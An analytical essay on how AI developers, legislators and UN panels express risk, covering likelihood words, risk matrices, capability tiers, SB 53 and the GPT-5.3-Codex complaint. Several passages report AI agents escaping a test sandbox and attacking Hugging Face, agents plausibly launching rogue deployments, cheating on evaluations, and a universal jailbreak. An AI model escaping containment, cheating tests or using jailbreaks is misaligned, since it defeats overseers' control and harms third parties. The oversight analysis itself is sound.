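Even readers who know the official ranges have less information than the author. In ICD 203, "almost no chance" covers both 1% and 4%. In the earlier example about precaution, safeguards were worth their cost if the chance of danger was above 2%. An official who gets only the phrase can't tell whether to ask for the safeguards.

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy for forecasts, shows how much rounding costs on average. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

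p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is unavoidable because the event itself is uncertain. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong number. Suppose an analyst correctly estimates 6% and writes "very unlikely", and a reader takes that to mean 12.5%, the midpoint of the range. This adds 0.065², or about 0.004, to the unavoidable 0.056, making the expected score about 7.5% worse.

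The calculation assumes that the analyst could tell 6% from 12.5%. If the difference was noise, rounding would lose nothing and might help. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), with 888,328 numerical forecasts from a tournament on world politics. They rounded the forecasts to categories like those that intelligence analysts use and scored both versions. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the loss did not depend on very high or very low probabilities or on events in the near future.

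People in the tournament made many forecasts and later learned how each question turned out. Someone who estimates the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic gets almost no such feedback, so the finer differences in those estimates may well be noise. The tournament's result applies better to questions that resolve within months, such as whether the next model will pass a particular test.

### A smaller risk with a higher rating

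Organisations often rate a risk's probability and severity separately, then look up the combination in a grid called a risk matrix. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox showed that such a grid can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. This can happen even in a two-by-two grid, such as one covering harms of up to $1 billion.

| | Damage below $500 million | Damage above $500 million |
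|---|---|---|
| Chance above 50% | Medium | High |
| Chance below 50% | Low | Medium |

Risk A has a 70% chance of causing $50 million in damage, an expected loss of $35 million. Risk B has a 40% chance of causing $350 million in damage, an expected loss of $140 million. The grid rates Risk A "medium" and Risk B "low", even though Risk B's expected loss is four times as large.

This can happen systematically, as it does among risks whose chance, as a fraction, and damage, in billions of dollars, add up to 0.75, like A and B. Every such risk rated "low" has an expected loss of at least $125 million, and every one rated "medium" has a smaller one. An official choosing between a "low" and a "medium" risk who always dealt with the "medium" one first would be wrong every time, while tossing a coin would be right half the time.

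The problem is worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common, as in many kinds of AI misuse. A finer grid makes the errors smaller but doesn't remove them. Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

Developers' capability tiers mostly have one dimension, so using them alone can't lead to this mistake. But an official who combined a capability tier with a likelihood word to decide which model to examine first would be building such a grid. Where rough numbers exist, multiplying them avoids the problem.

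### From climate reports to system cards

None of these experiments used an AI system card. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* proposes a one-page report card for AI risks but leaves testing whether the card is useful to readers for future work. For now, people who write or read system cards have to judge which of the older findings apply.

The results on likelihood words probably do apply to AI evaluation reports, since nothing about AI would make readers agree more on what "unlikely" means. More than half of Wintle and colleagues' participants never opened a table that was one click away. OpenAI defines "High" in a separate document, its *Preparedness Framework*, so many readers of a system card probably never look up the definition. A developer could print the definition next to the tier.

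Words for small probabilities need the most care, because many AI reports are about rare disasters. European drug leaflets call a side effect "rare" if it affects between 1 and 10 patients in 10,000. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a 2021 review, found that readers' average estimate for "rare" was 10%, which is 100 times the upper limit of that range. If people read "very low risk" in a similar way, their estimates could be 100 times the developer's.

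A printed number won't help when the event is vague. Budescu and colleagues found that readers gave "likely" higher values in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot and cold nights than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level, although other differences between the sentences may have contributed. They advise authors to define the event precisely before attaching a probability to it. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns models that "significantly help" people make weapons, so two readers who both see "10%" may still disagree about which event it refers to.

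The findings apply less clearly to tiers. "High" has no correct percentage, so an experiment can't use the same method to count how many readers interpret it correctly. A tier also specifies required safeguards, and readers may agree about those while disagreeing about the danger. Some readers may find "High" alarming, while others may find it reassuring because stronger safeguards now apply. The climate and intelligence studies provide no evidence about which reaction is more common.

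Officials who read many system cards might also learn a developer's scale better than a volunteer learns the IPCC's in under an hour. But experience doesn't always help. Wintle and colleagues cite research showing that weather forecasters, who are trained to match phrases to numbers, vary as much as other people when the context changes. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority, calls for studies that include decision-makers, who may reach different conclusions depending on how an author presents the uncertainty.

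Such a study would be cheap to run. Researchers could give officials the same page of a system card, with the tier randomly shown as "High", "High (precautionary)" or "High (demonstrated)". They could then ask each official how likely the model is to have the dangerous ability and whether they would ask for a delay.

### The case for words

Authors who prefer words worry most about false precision. A figure such as 12% looks like the result of a calculation, even if three people agreed on it in a meeting. Words also let authors who disagree sign the same report. If one expert thinks the chance is 10% and another 30%, both can accept "unlikely".

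Experts' numerical estimates are often poor too. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) describes a survey in which officials estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Civilian and military officials, men and women, and Americans and non-Americans were all overconfident. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a 2022 review, reports the same weakness in people's intuitive probabilities generally. Replacing an overconfident 5% with "unlikely" leaves the error in place and makes it harder to detect later.

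*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that national security professionals who were given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. This contradicts the worry that numbers make officials act too boldly. When the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, however, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at estimating. The objection to numbers is therefore stronger for people who write AI reports than for those who read them.

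Budescu writes that people overwhelmingly prefer to express uncertainty in words because it feels more natural. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, adds that the preference may be strategic. An author who writes "possible" is hard to prove wrong whatever happens, and a company that expects lawsuits has an obvious reason to value that.

Authors can meet most of these objections by giving both a word and a range. In the 2009 experiment, readers who saw a narrow range beside "very likely" gave ranges about 11 points wide, compared with 23 points for those who saw the full official range. Readers could therefore tell a precise estimate from a vague one, and an author with little evidence can print a wide range without pretending to know more.

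A Canadian intelligence unit added numbers to the likelihood words in its reports from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)", Wintle and colleagues recount. Staff at first resisted, particularly over percentages, because readers might think the figures had been measured scientifically. According to Barnes, staff got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their judgements, but Barnes had promoted the trial and was describing only one unit.

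The objection is strongest when authors have no real basis for any range, as may be true of some catastrophic risks. But leaving out the range doesn't solve this problem, because readers will still turn "very unlikely" into a number. Such authors could follow the IPCC's practice and describe the evidence without saying how likely the event is.

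## How a category gains authority with regulators

A label such as "High" binds nobody outside the company that assigns it. It gains legal force when legislators write the category into law or require developers to publish and follow their own categories. Officials may also act on a category that has no legal force, because they trust the people who assigned it or because an incident has already alarmed them.

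### Categories that legislators define

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" have extra duties. Article 51 presumes in effect that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. On artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code say that OpenAI's o3 is one of the models affected.

A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs

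6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ calculations

This is just under the limit. With 20 trillion tokens the figure is 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the presumption applies, although the two models would probably have very similar abilities.

Such a rule is attractive because nobody has to test for a dangerous ability before it applies. A developer can work out the figure in advance, without relying on expert judgement. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and better training methods let developers get the same ability from fewer calculations. The Act therefore lets a developer argue that a model above the limit is an exception, and lets the European Commission add a model below it to the category, so the limit mainly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case.

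The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sets a limit ten times as high as the EU's. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations is therefore presumed risky in the EU but isn't a frontier model in California. Most of the bill's duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

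### Tiers that developers have to write

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to reduce the risks. Emmerson and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which tests would provide meaningful evidence. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills part of this gap. Independent experts drafted the Code. The Commission describes it as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

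A developer that signs the Code must describe and justify its risk tiers in a safety framework and outline the safeguards for each. For each risk with tiers, it must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier its models have reached so far. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose their own acceptable level of risk but must set it in advance.

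Measure 4.1 of the Code adds that tiers must be measurable, must refer to what a model can do, and must include at least one that the model has not reached. The rules for estimating a risk are looser. Measure 3.4 accepts a qualitative score such as "moderate" or "critical", or a matrix that combines a word for probability, such as "unlikely", with a word for impact, such as "high". Developers may use percentages and amounts of money instead.

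A European official can receive an estimate that satisfies the Code but contains no numbers. Measure 3.4 doesn't give "unlikely" a range, so the developer and the official may have quite different probabilities in mind. Cox showed that a risk matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Allowing estimates without numbers avoids false precision, but the drafters could still have required developers to define each likelihood word.

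Developers must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, says the margin must allow for gaps in the tests and for safeguards that might fail. The Code does not set the size of the margin. Suppose a tier starts at a 20% success rate on some task and a model scores 12%. If better elicitation has typically raised such scores by half, the developer should plan for 18%, and the model stays below the tier. If it has typically doubled them, the developer should plan for 24%, and the model belongs in the tier. The official needs to know which assumption the developer made.

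Signatories to the Code accept that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless they can "conclusively" rule out a risk with simpler ones. They also recognise the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. A developer with weak evidence should therefore do more work, which reduces the incentive to test poorly.

Much of the Code's influence comes from letting officials see developers' frameworks and how they change. Developers must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, and of each update, within five business days of confirming it. Each update needs a change log that explains what changed and why, so the AI Office can tell when a developer changes a threshold shortly before releasing a model, as Anthropic did with CB-2.

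The Code has at least encouraged developers to discuss risk as well as capability. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the EU's term "systemic risk", OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. By contrast, the tiers in its Preparedness Framework describe only what a model can do.

### Holding developers to what they publish

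California's SB 53 lets large developers set their own tiers. Each must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The developer must then follow its own framework. A policy that began as a voluntary promise can therefore become enforceable, even though no official approved its contents.

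The law also requires large developers, before or when they release a new frontier model, to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. These summaries can appear in a system card, so a sentence such as "we are treating this model as High" can be part of a legally required disclosure.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The law contains no similar exception for a developer that sincerely misreads its own framework and fails to follow it.

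The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while revising the bill. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

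Legislators also kept control of the definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General redefine terms such as "frontier model". In the final law, a state department recommends changes and the Legislature decides. This makes it harder for one official to widen the law, but a computing threshold could be out of date for some time before the Legislature changes it.

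California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A cyber attack that caused $20 billion in property damage could meet that threshold and be far too small to meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". An official who reads that a model is below "High" therefore can't assume that it poses no catastrophic risk under SB 53.

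A law that holds developers to their own words also gives them a reason to promise little. If a developer's framework requires its filters to stop 99% of a standard set of attacks and they stop only 97%, the developer has broken its framework. Another developer whose framework calls for "appropriate" filters probably hasn't broken it, even if its filters stop only 80% of the same attacks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, describes the law's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

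A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so critics can compare the two. Customers and journalists may also punish a company for an obviously empty framework. But a company that chooses vague wording from the start has no change to justify.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

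Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's law by requiring outside confirmation. California's law requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors and to report how far they took part in assessing a model. A developer could apparently comply by truthfully reporting that they took very little part. Outside confirmation makes it harder for a company to claim safeguards that don't exist, but its value depends on the auditor's access and on what the auditor confirms. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework could approve a dangerous model that falls below a badly drawn threshold.

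### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which had been in force for about a month. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the accusation could become the first test of the law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, which, as a precaution, it was treating as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had not implemented the misalignment safeguards that its own framework required for such a model.

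The dispute concerns one row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For High capability in cyber, the row has the following contents.

| Column | High capability in cyber |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks |
| Associated risk | Attackers could launch many more attacks. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model could also get around OpenAI's own controls |
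| Safeguards | Security controls, protection against misuse for external release, and protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use |

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risks column. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment and doesn't mention autonomy. On the Midas Project's reading, a High cyber rating alone triggers the requirement.

OpenAI reads the columns together. In the model's system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it meant to require these safeguards only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and promised to make this clearer in future versions. OpenAI told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy and that the company was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the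 documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

The table's structure gives OpenAI's reading some support. The column heading describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", and the only risk in the row that involves misalignment is the one that mentions autonomy. The row for High capability in biology, which has no such risk, requires no protection against misalignment. But OpenAI could easily have written "if the model also has long-range autonomy" beside the requirement, and an official reading a list of required safeguards would not expect an exception in a different column.

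OpenAI's claim about the model itself is weaker. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. Some evidence in the same card suggests the model had a good deal of autonomy. OpenAI wrote that its results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, the US government's testing centre, saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of long attacks, which supports OpenAI's view.

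OpenAI also applied a different burden of proof to each ability. It treated the model as High in cyber because it could not rule out that the model could automate whole attacks, but for autonomy it relied on having no evidence yet that the model had enough. The two abilities overlap a great deal, because the framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out something like a High-level cyber attack without human direction. A model that can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target can presumably do much of this. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, the requirement would have applied even under OpenAI's own reading of it.

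OpenAI also appears to have lacked some of the safeguards that the clause would have required. It had been monitoring its staff's use of these models for five months, but only after the fact, and it said this monitoring was not adequate for the kind of report it would need on the risks of internal use. The Attorney General would not have to show that the model caused harm, since failing to comply with a published framework is itself a violation.

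SB 53 does not specify how a court should read an ambiguous framework. In contract disputes, judges often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project. But a safety framework isn't a contract, and a judge might give more weight to what the company meant. OpenAI's explanation also raises the question of whether the note in the system card only clarified the rule or materially changed it. If it materially changed the rule, OpenAI had 30 days to publish a modified framework with a justification. Otherwise, OpenAI could wait for the next version to rewrite the rule.

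The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As far as is publicly known, no penalty or ruling has followed, so nobody has settled which reading is correct.

The complaint shows how much a precautionary label can matter even without a ruling. If OpenAI had kept the model below High, as it did with GPT-5.2-Codex, the Midas Project could not have relied on this clause. OpenAI's whole defence, as Nolan reports it, was about autonomy, and the company does not seem to have argued that a precautionary rating carries fewer duties than a demonstrated one.

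### Astra and the incidents of the summer

Officials were already alarmed when OpenAI first linked Astra to its Critical tier on 7 August 2026. In July, OpenAI had tested the hacking ability of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The test environment should have been isolated from the internet, but the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

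On 4 August a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI about the attack. They called the company's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States" and said they would take decisive action. They objected in particular that OpenAI had run the test without the filters that normally stop its models from risky hacking.

The letter came three days before OpenAI's announcement about Astra, so the label can't have caused it. The attorneys general also didn't need a tier for their legal argument. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that the coalition believed OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, which existed long before anyone sorted AI models into tiers.

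SB 53's incident rules might not have helped much. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", but most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and must show that catastrophic risk is materially higher. Lawyers could disagree about whether an escape from a hacking test qualifies.

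It is also hard to attribute OpenAI's own response to the Critical label. OpenAI paused some of its training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. In *Path to Astra*, it writes that it did so after the Hugging Face incident, to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. When OpenAI first raised the possibility of Critical capability, it promised to work with government agencies to test the model. But the US and British testing institutes had already been given early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, so government testing did not begin with the Critical tier.

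Officials have also intervened over Anthropic's models, although its policy has no cyber tier and so no rating of that kind could have prompted them. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Anthropic announced that it was suspending access and said the US government had cited national security.

Officials seem to respond more readily to events and to their own judgement than to a developer's risk scale, though the three cases here are too few for a firm conclusion. The High label for GPT-5.3-Codex, which came without a major incident, led to a complaint from a private group but no known official action. The attack on Hugging Face led to a letter from the attorneys general within weeks, before the Critical label existed. The US government was concerned about Anthropic's models even though no cyber tier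 applied to them.

The Critical label may still have made regulators take the incidents more seriously afterwards. This effect is very hard to measure because the same growth in hacking ability led to both the label and the incidents. The clearest evidence would be an official decision that cites the label and that the incidents alone would not explain.

The label could matter most through OpenAI's own framework, which says that for a model with Critical cyber capability, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. California's law makes a large developer's published framework binding, so an official could ask when OpenAI specified those safeguards and controls for Astra, and whether development stopped until then. Without the Critical rating, this rule would not have required OpenAI to halt.

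### Findings by government institutes

A government institute's findings, like a company's, don't bind anyone, though they sound more official. AISI is part of a British government department and is not a regulator. CAISI belongs to NIST and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and neither institute can stop a release by publishing a bad result.

The tests of GPT-5.3-Codex are an example. In about ten hours, AISI's testers developed a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards that works for many different requests. It succeeded at least once in 200 attempts on about 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests. If every request was equally hard and the attempts were independent, this is a success rate of about 0.75% per attempt:

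1 − (1 − 0.0075)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

A patient attacker could therefore expect to succeed with most requests, although hundreds of attempts might attract attention. OpenAI reported the result in its system card, judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough, and released the model. It argued that jailbreaks would be hard to discover and that monitoring would catch people who used them. This judgement may have been reasonable, but OpenAI had sole authority to make it.

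Government findings can gain legal weight indirectly. Under SB 53, a developer must describe how it incorporates national standards into its framework. A developer that promises in its framework to follow NIST's guidance must then do so. Under the EU Code, a developer must describe whether and how input from governments influences its decision to go ahead with a model. If a developer wrote that it would not release a model until AISI had tested it, its framework would give AISI a role that no British law does.

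Officials can also use a finding in political arguments. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, less capable and less secure than leading American models. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, presented it as evidence that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI is part of his department and its result supported his policy, so this doesn't show that he would have accepted an unwelcome finding.

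### Developers' thresholds in a United Nations report

A category can also gain standing when a respected body repeats it. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026, a panel of 40 experts argues that independent scientific assessment is urgent because of circumstances that "change the regulatory stakes". One such circumstance is that leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed their own risk thresholds.

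The panel adds that developers define these thresholds themselves, without standardised tests or outside verification, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. So it uses the thresholds as a reason to investigate, without claiming that they measure danger correctly. Its mandate is to inform policy without recommending any.

The panel's argument is stronger because it cites what companies did as well as what they wrote. Holding back a product costs money, so a company that does so is probably more worried than one that only prints "High" in a system card. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because a limited release can also be good publicity or give a company time to build enough computing capacity for all its customers.

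According to the United Nations (2026), the panel was to present its findings to governments in Geneva within a week of publication. An official there could have heard from scientists with no stake in the companies that dangerous models had crossed risk thresholds, and not noticed that the companies had set those thresholds. That caveat is in a separate sentence, which a summary could easily omit.

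### Why people accept a category

Legal force only partly explains why such categories spread. The UN panel had no duty to mention developers' thresholds, and journalists repeat "High" though no law requires it. Researchers who study how science influences policy have proposed several other explanations.

Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the idea of a boundary object in a 1989 study of a zoology museum in Berkeley. The museum depended on professional scientists, amateur collectors, trappers and administrators, who wanted different things from it. They could cooperate because they shared objects such as specimens and standard field forms, which each group understood in its own way. A boundary object is flexible enough to suit each group's needs, but stable enough that everyone recognises it as the same thing.

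"High" fits this description well. OpenAI's staff use it to decide on safeguards, journalists use it to describe danger, and the Midas Project used it to identify a legal duty. They didn't have to agree on a definition first. A survey by Emmerson and colleagues suggests why such a label spreads more easily than its caveats. Of 21 people who tried their risk dashboard, 20 said they understood what a score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. This is weak evidence because the participants were volunteers judging their own understanding.

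The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex shows where this flexibility becomes a problem. A court deciding on a penalty needs the word to have one meaning, but people who had been using it without trouble disagreed about what followed from it. The theory is less useful for explaining the official response to the Hugging Face attack. The attorneys general could describe a break-in without a shared technical category because everyone already understands what a break-in is.

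Sheila Jasanoff studied the scientists who advise American regulatory agencies, and in 1990 described what they produce as "serviceable truth". It has to be scientifically acceptable and support a reasoned decision. It should also assure people exposed to a risk that nobody has sacrificed their interests while waiting for a certainty that science can't provide. Much of its authority comes from how it was produced, including who took part and whether others could object.

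Precautionary classification seems to meet part of this standard, since the developer acts before it is certain, but the process is its weak point. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the evidence, and then interpreted its own rule when critics complained. Its conclusion may have been right, but the people exposed to the risk had little reason to feel represented. Astra's Critical rating had stronger evidence, including attacks on real software, and OpenAI promised government tests, but OpenAI still made the decision. On Jasanoff's account, outside confirmation of the kind Illinois requires should give a category more authority even if the category itself stays the same.

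The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations is a crude measure of danger, but elected legislators approved it in public, and a developer can contest how it applies to a particular model. Officials can therefore rely on it without believing that a model becomes dangerous at exactly that point.

In a 1998 study of climate sensitivity, Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues examined how a category can last while its scientific basis changes. An American expert panel estimated climate sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1979, and later assessments kept that range through the mid-1990s even though the models changed a great deal. Experts changed their reasons for the range, and their interpretation of it, more readily than the numbers. The researchers called the range an anchoring device because it held the scientific and political discussion in place.

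The American threshold of 10²⁶ calculations has a similar history. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, required developers to report models above it to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators used the same figure in SB 53, in almost the same words, and New York's used it in the RAISE Act. It now serves a different purpose, determining who must publish a safety framework. Legislators may have copied the figure for convenience, because companies already knew it. That reason would have little to do with whether models become dangerous at that point.

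OpenAI's High tier has also kept its name while its contents have changed, for instance in the company's 2025 framework rewrite. Anchoring explains less about Critical, because OpenAI had never used that tier for a model before Astra. Officials had no earlier case to compare it with, but they did have a recent attack to react to.

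## The case for and against one common scale

If developers and testing institutes adopted a common scale, with the same terms and definitions, an official could read system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic and a report from a government institute without learning three vocabularies. Some shared terms already exist, but they mostly concern how to run a test or manage a risk and don't establish what "High" or "unlikely" means.

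### Shared terms so far

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes definitions of risk terms and a glossary for AI, but its standards give "risk" two meanings. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains, ISO's general standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities. Its safety guide, written with another standards body, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A developer and a safety regulator could therefore both cite ISO and mean different things by "risk". For example, a delayed product launch is a risk to the developer under the general definition, but not under the safety definition unless someone could get hurt.

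The main AI risk standards date from 2023 and mostly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that the newer practices of leading developers often don't fit established risk management. In the established process, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept before it analyses the risk. SaferAI's review found that AI developers rarely state such a limit.

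The United Nations panel's preliminary report lists several groups working on common approaches: ISO's AI subcommittee, the engineering body IEEE, the network of government AI institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The panel calls each "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and finds no comparable evaluation standards across jurisdictions.

The most practical results so far concern testing. The institutes' guidance on automated tests and the STREAM checklist both call for evaluators to report how uncertain a score is. Developers could all follow both documents and still set different thresholds for "High".

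### How two international reports express certainty

Governments have received two broad scientific assessments of AI, the *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026 and the UN panel's report in July. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chaired the first and co-chairs the panel that wrote the second. The panel also cites the earlier report several times, so officials shouldn't treat agreement between the two as two independent findings.

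Neither summary attaches confidence grades to its findings. In the February report, Bengio and colleagues mostly use ordinary words. They write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" and that adoption "likely" remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The first "likely" is a prediction about work and the second is an estimate of a current statistic, and neither comes with a range. They also call it "plausible" that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at the current rate or accelerate dramatically, which rules out very little.

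The International AI Safety Report 2026 tells readers where experts disagree, for example on whether new jobs will offset the ones lost. Each section lists gaps in the evidence. This edition adds forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to show policymakers the range of possible outcomes.

Without fixed terms, the wording of a finding can change within one report. Bengio and colleagues describe three times how companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because of worries about biological weapons:

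- In the list of key developments, tests "could not rule out" that the models could "meaningfully help" novices.
- In the executive summary, developers "could not exclude" that the models could "assist" novices.
- In the introduction, developers were unable to "confidently rule out" such assistance.

A model that explains a textbook chapter assists a novice, but it may not provide meaningful help. A developer that thinks its model is probably harmless, but isn't sure, has not "confidently" ruled out the danger. The authors probably meant the same thing by all three of these wordings, but a lawyer or a careful official could read them as three different findings.

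The UN panel also relies on prose, warning that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" without saying how probable this is. In a United Nations press release, Bengio said that science "cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. This would be true whether the chance were one in a million or one in two.

The panel is more informative about economics. It gives forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold. It also reports that forecasters in one large survey disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less about whether AI would advance. A separate section lists the questions on which the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions, including how far AI raises the risk that small groups will deliberately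 cause a pandemic.

The panel describes its members' agreement in a single statement for the whole report, which says that the findings represent "a broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, put it more strongly at a United Nations press briefing, calling the result "the minimum we all agree on". Readers can't tell from either statement which findings had dissenters.

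Ressa had described the drawback of consensus to the General Assembly in June. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), she said that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that governments would receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That floor can be far below the best estimate an official needs. If half the members put the chance of some harm at 5% and the other half at 40%, everyone accepts 5% as a minimum, but the average is 22.5%.

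People often compare the panel with the IPCC (United Nations University, 2025), but the panel had little time to grade each finding as the IPCC does. Its members took office in February and wrote the report in about a month and a half, by Ressa's account. Bengio told the General Assembly that a first report on this schedule could not be comprehensive. Lack of time probably partly explains the missing grades, though neither co-chair gave this reason.

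The panel will have more time for its first full annual report, due in 2027. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but the panel had full discretion over its text, so it could adopt a scale without negotiating each grade with diplomats.

### The case for a common scale

Supporters of a common scale can first point out that reports are hard to compare. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that current AI systems "lack the capabilities" to escape human control with no clear way to regain it. In May, METR concluded that AI agents inside four companies plausibly could have started small rogue deployments. The two conclusions are compatible, because METR also found that the agents could not have made such a deployment highly robust, but an official could easily think that one of them must be wrong. If both had used a shared list of defined events, the official would have seen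 that they were assessing different events.

Shared words don't guarantee comparable tests, however. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how it counted attempts at cheating. The United Nations panel wants evaluators to test the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, because a test of the model alone can miss what the system will do. If one developer tests only the model and another tests the deployed system, both may write "unlikely" about quite different things. Developers could reduce this problem by stating what they tested and running a small shared set of tasks under one scoring rule. If two models with the same label scored very differently on those tasks, readers would know that the label left out an important difference.

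A common scale might also reduce misreadings, but probably not by much. Many readers misunderstand a likelihood word even with its range beside it, and a developer can already print its own ranges. A common scale would also spare readers from switching between ranges. An official who reads "unlikely (below 10%)" in one system card and "unlikely (below 33%)" in the next may well apply the first range to the second card. The experiments on climate and intelligence reports mostly tested one scale at a time, so they can't show how often this happens.

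Developers also benefit from labels that make them look good, and they write their own definitions. Anthropic, for example, reworded its CB-2 threshold shortly before it assessed Claude Mythos 5 in a system card, and it didn't need anyone's permission. If an outside body owned the definition, no company could change it alone.

A developer that can't move the threshold can still choose an easier test or put less effort into elicitation. The temptation would grow if the label brought expensive duties, because a model just below the threshold would be much cheaper to release than one just above it. A fixed definition would still help critics, who could concentrate on the tests without also having to track changes in the wording.

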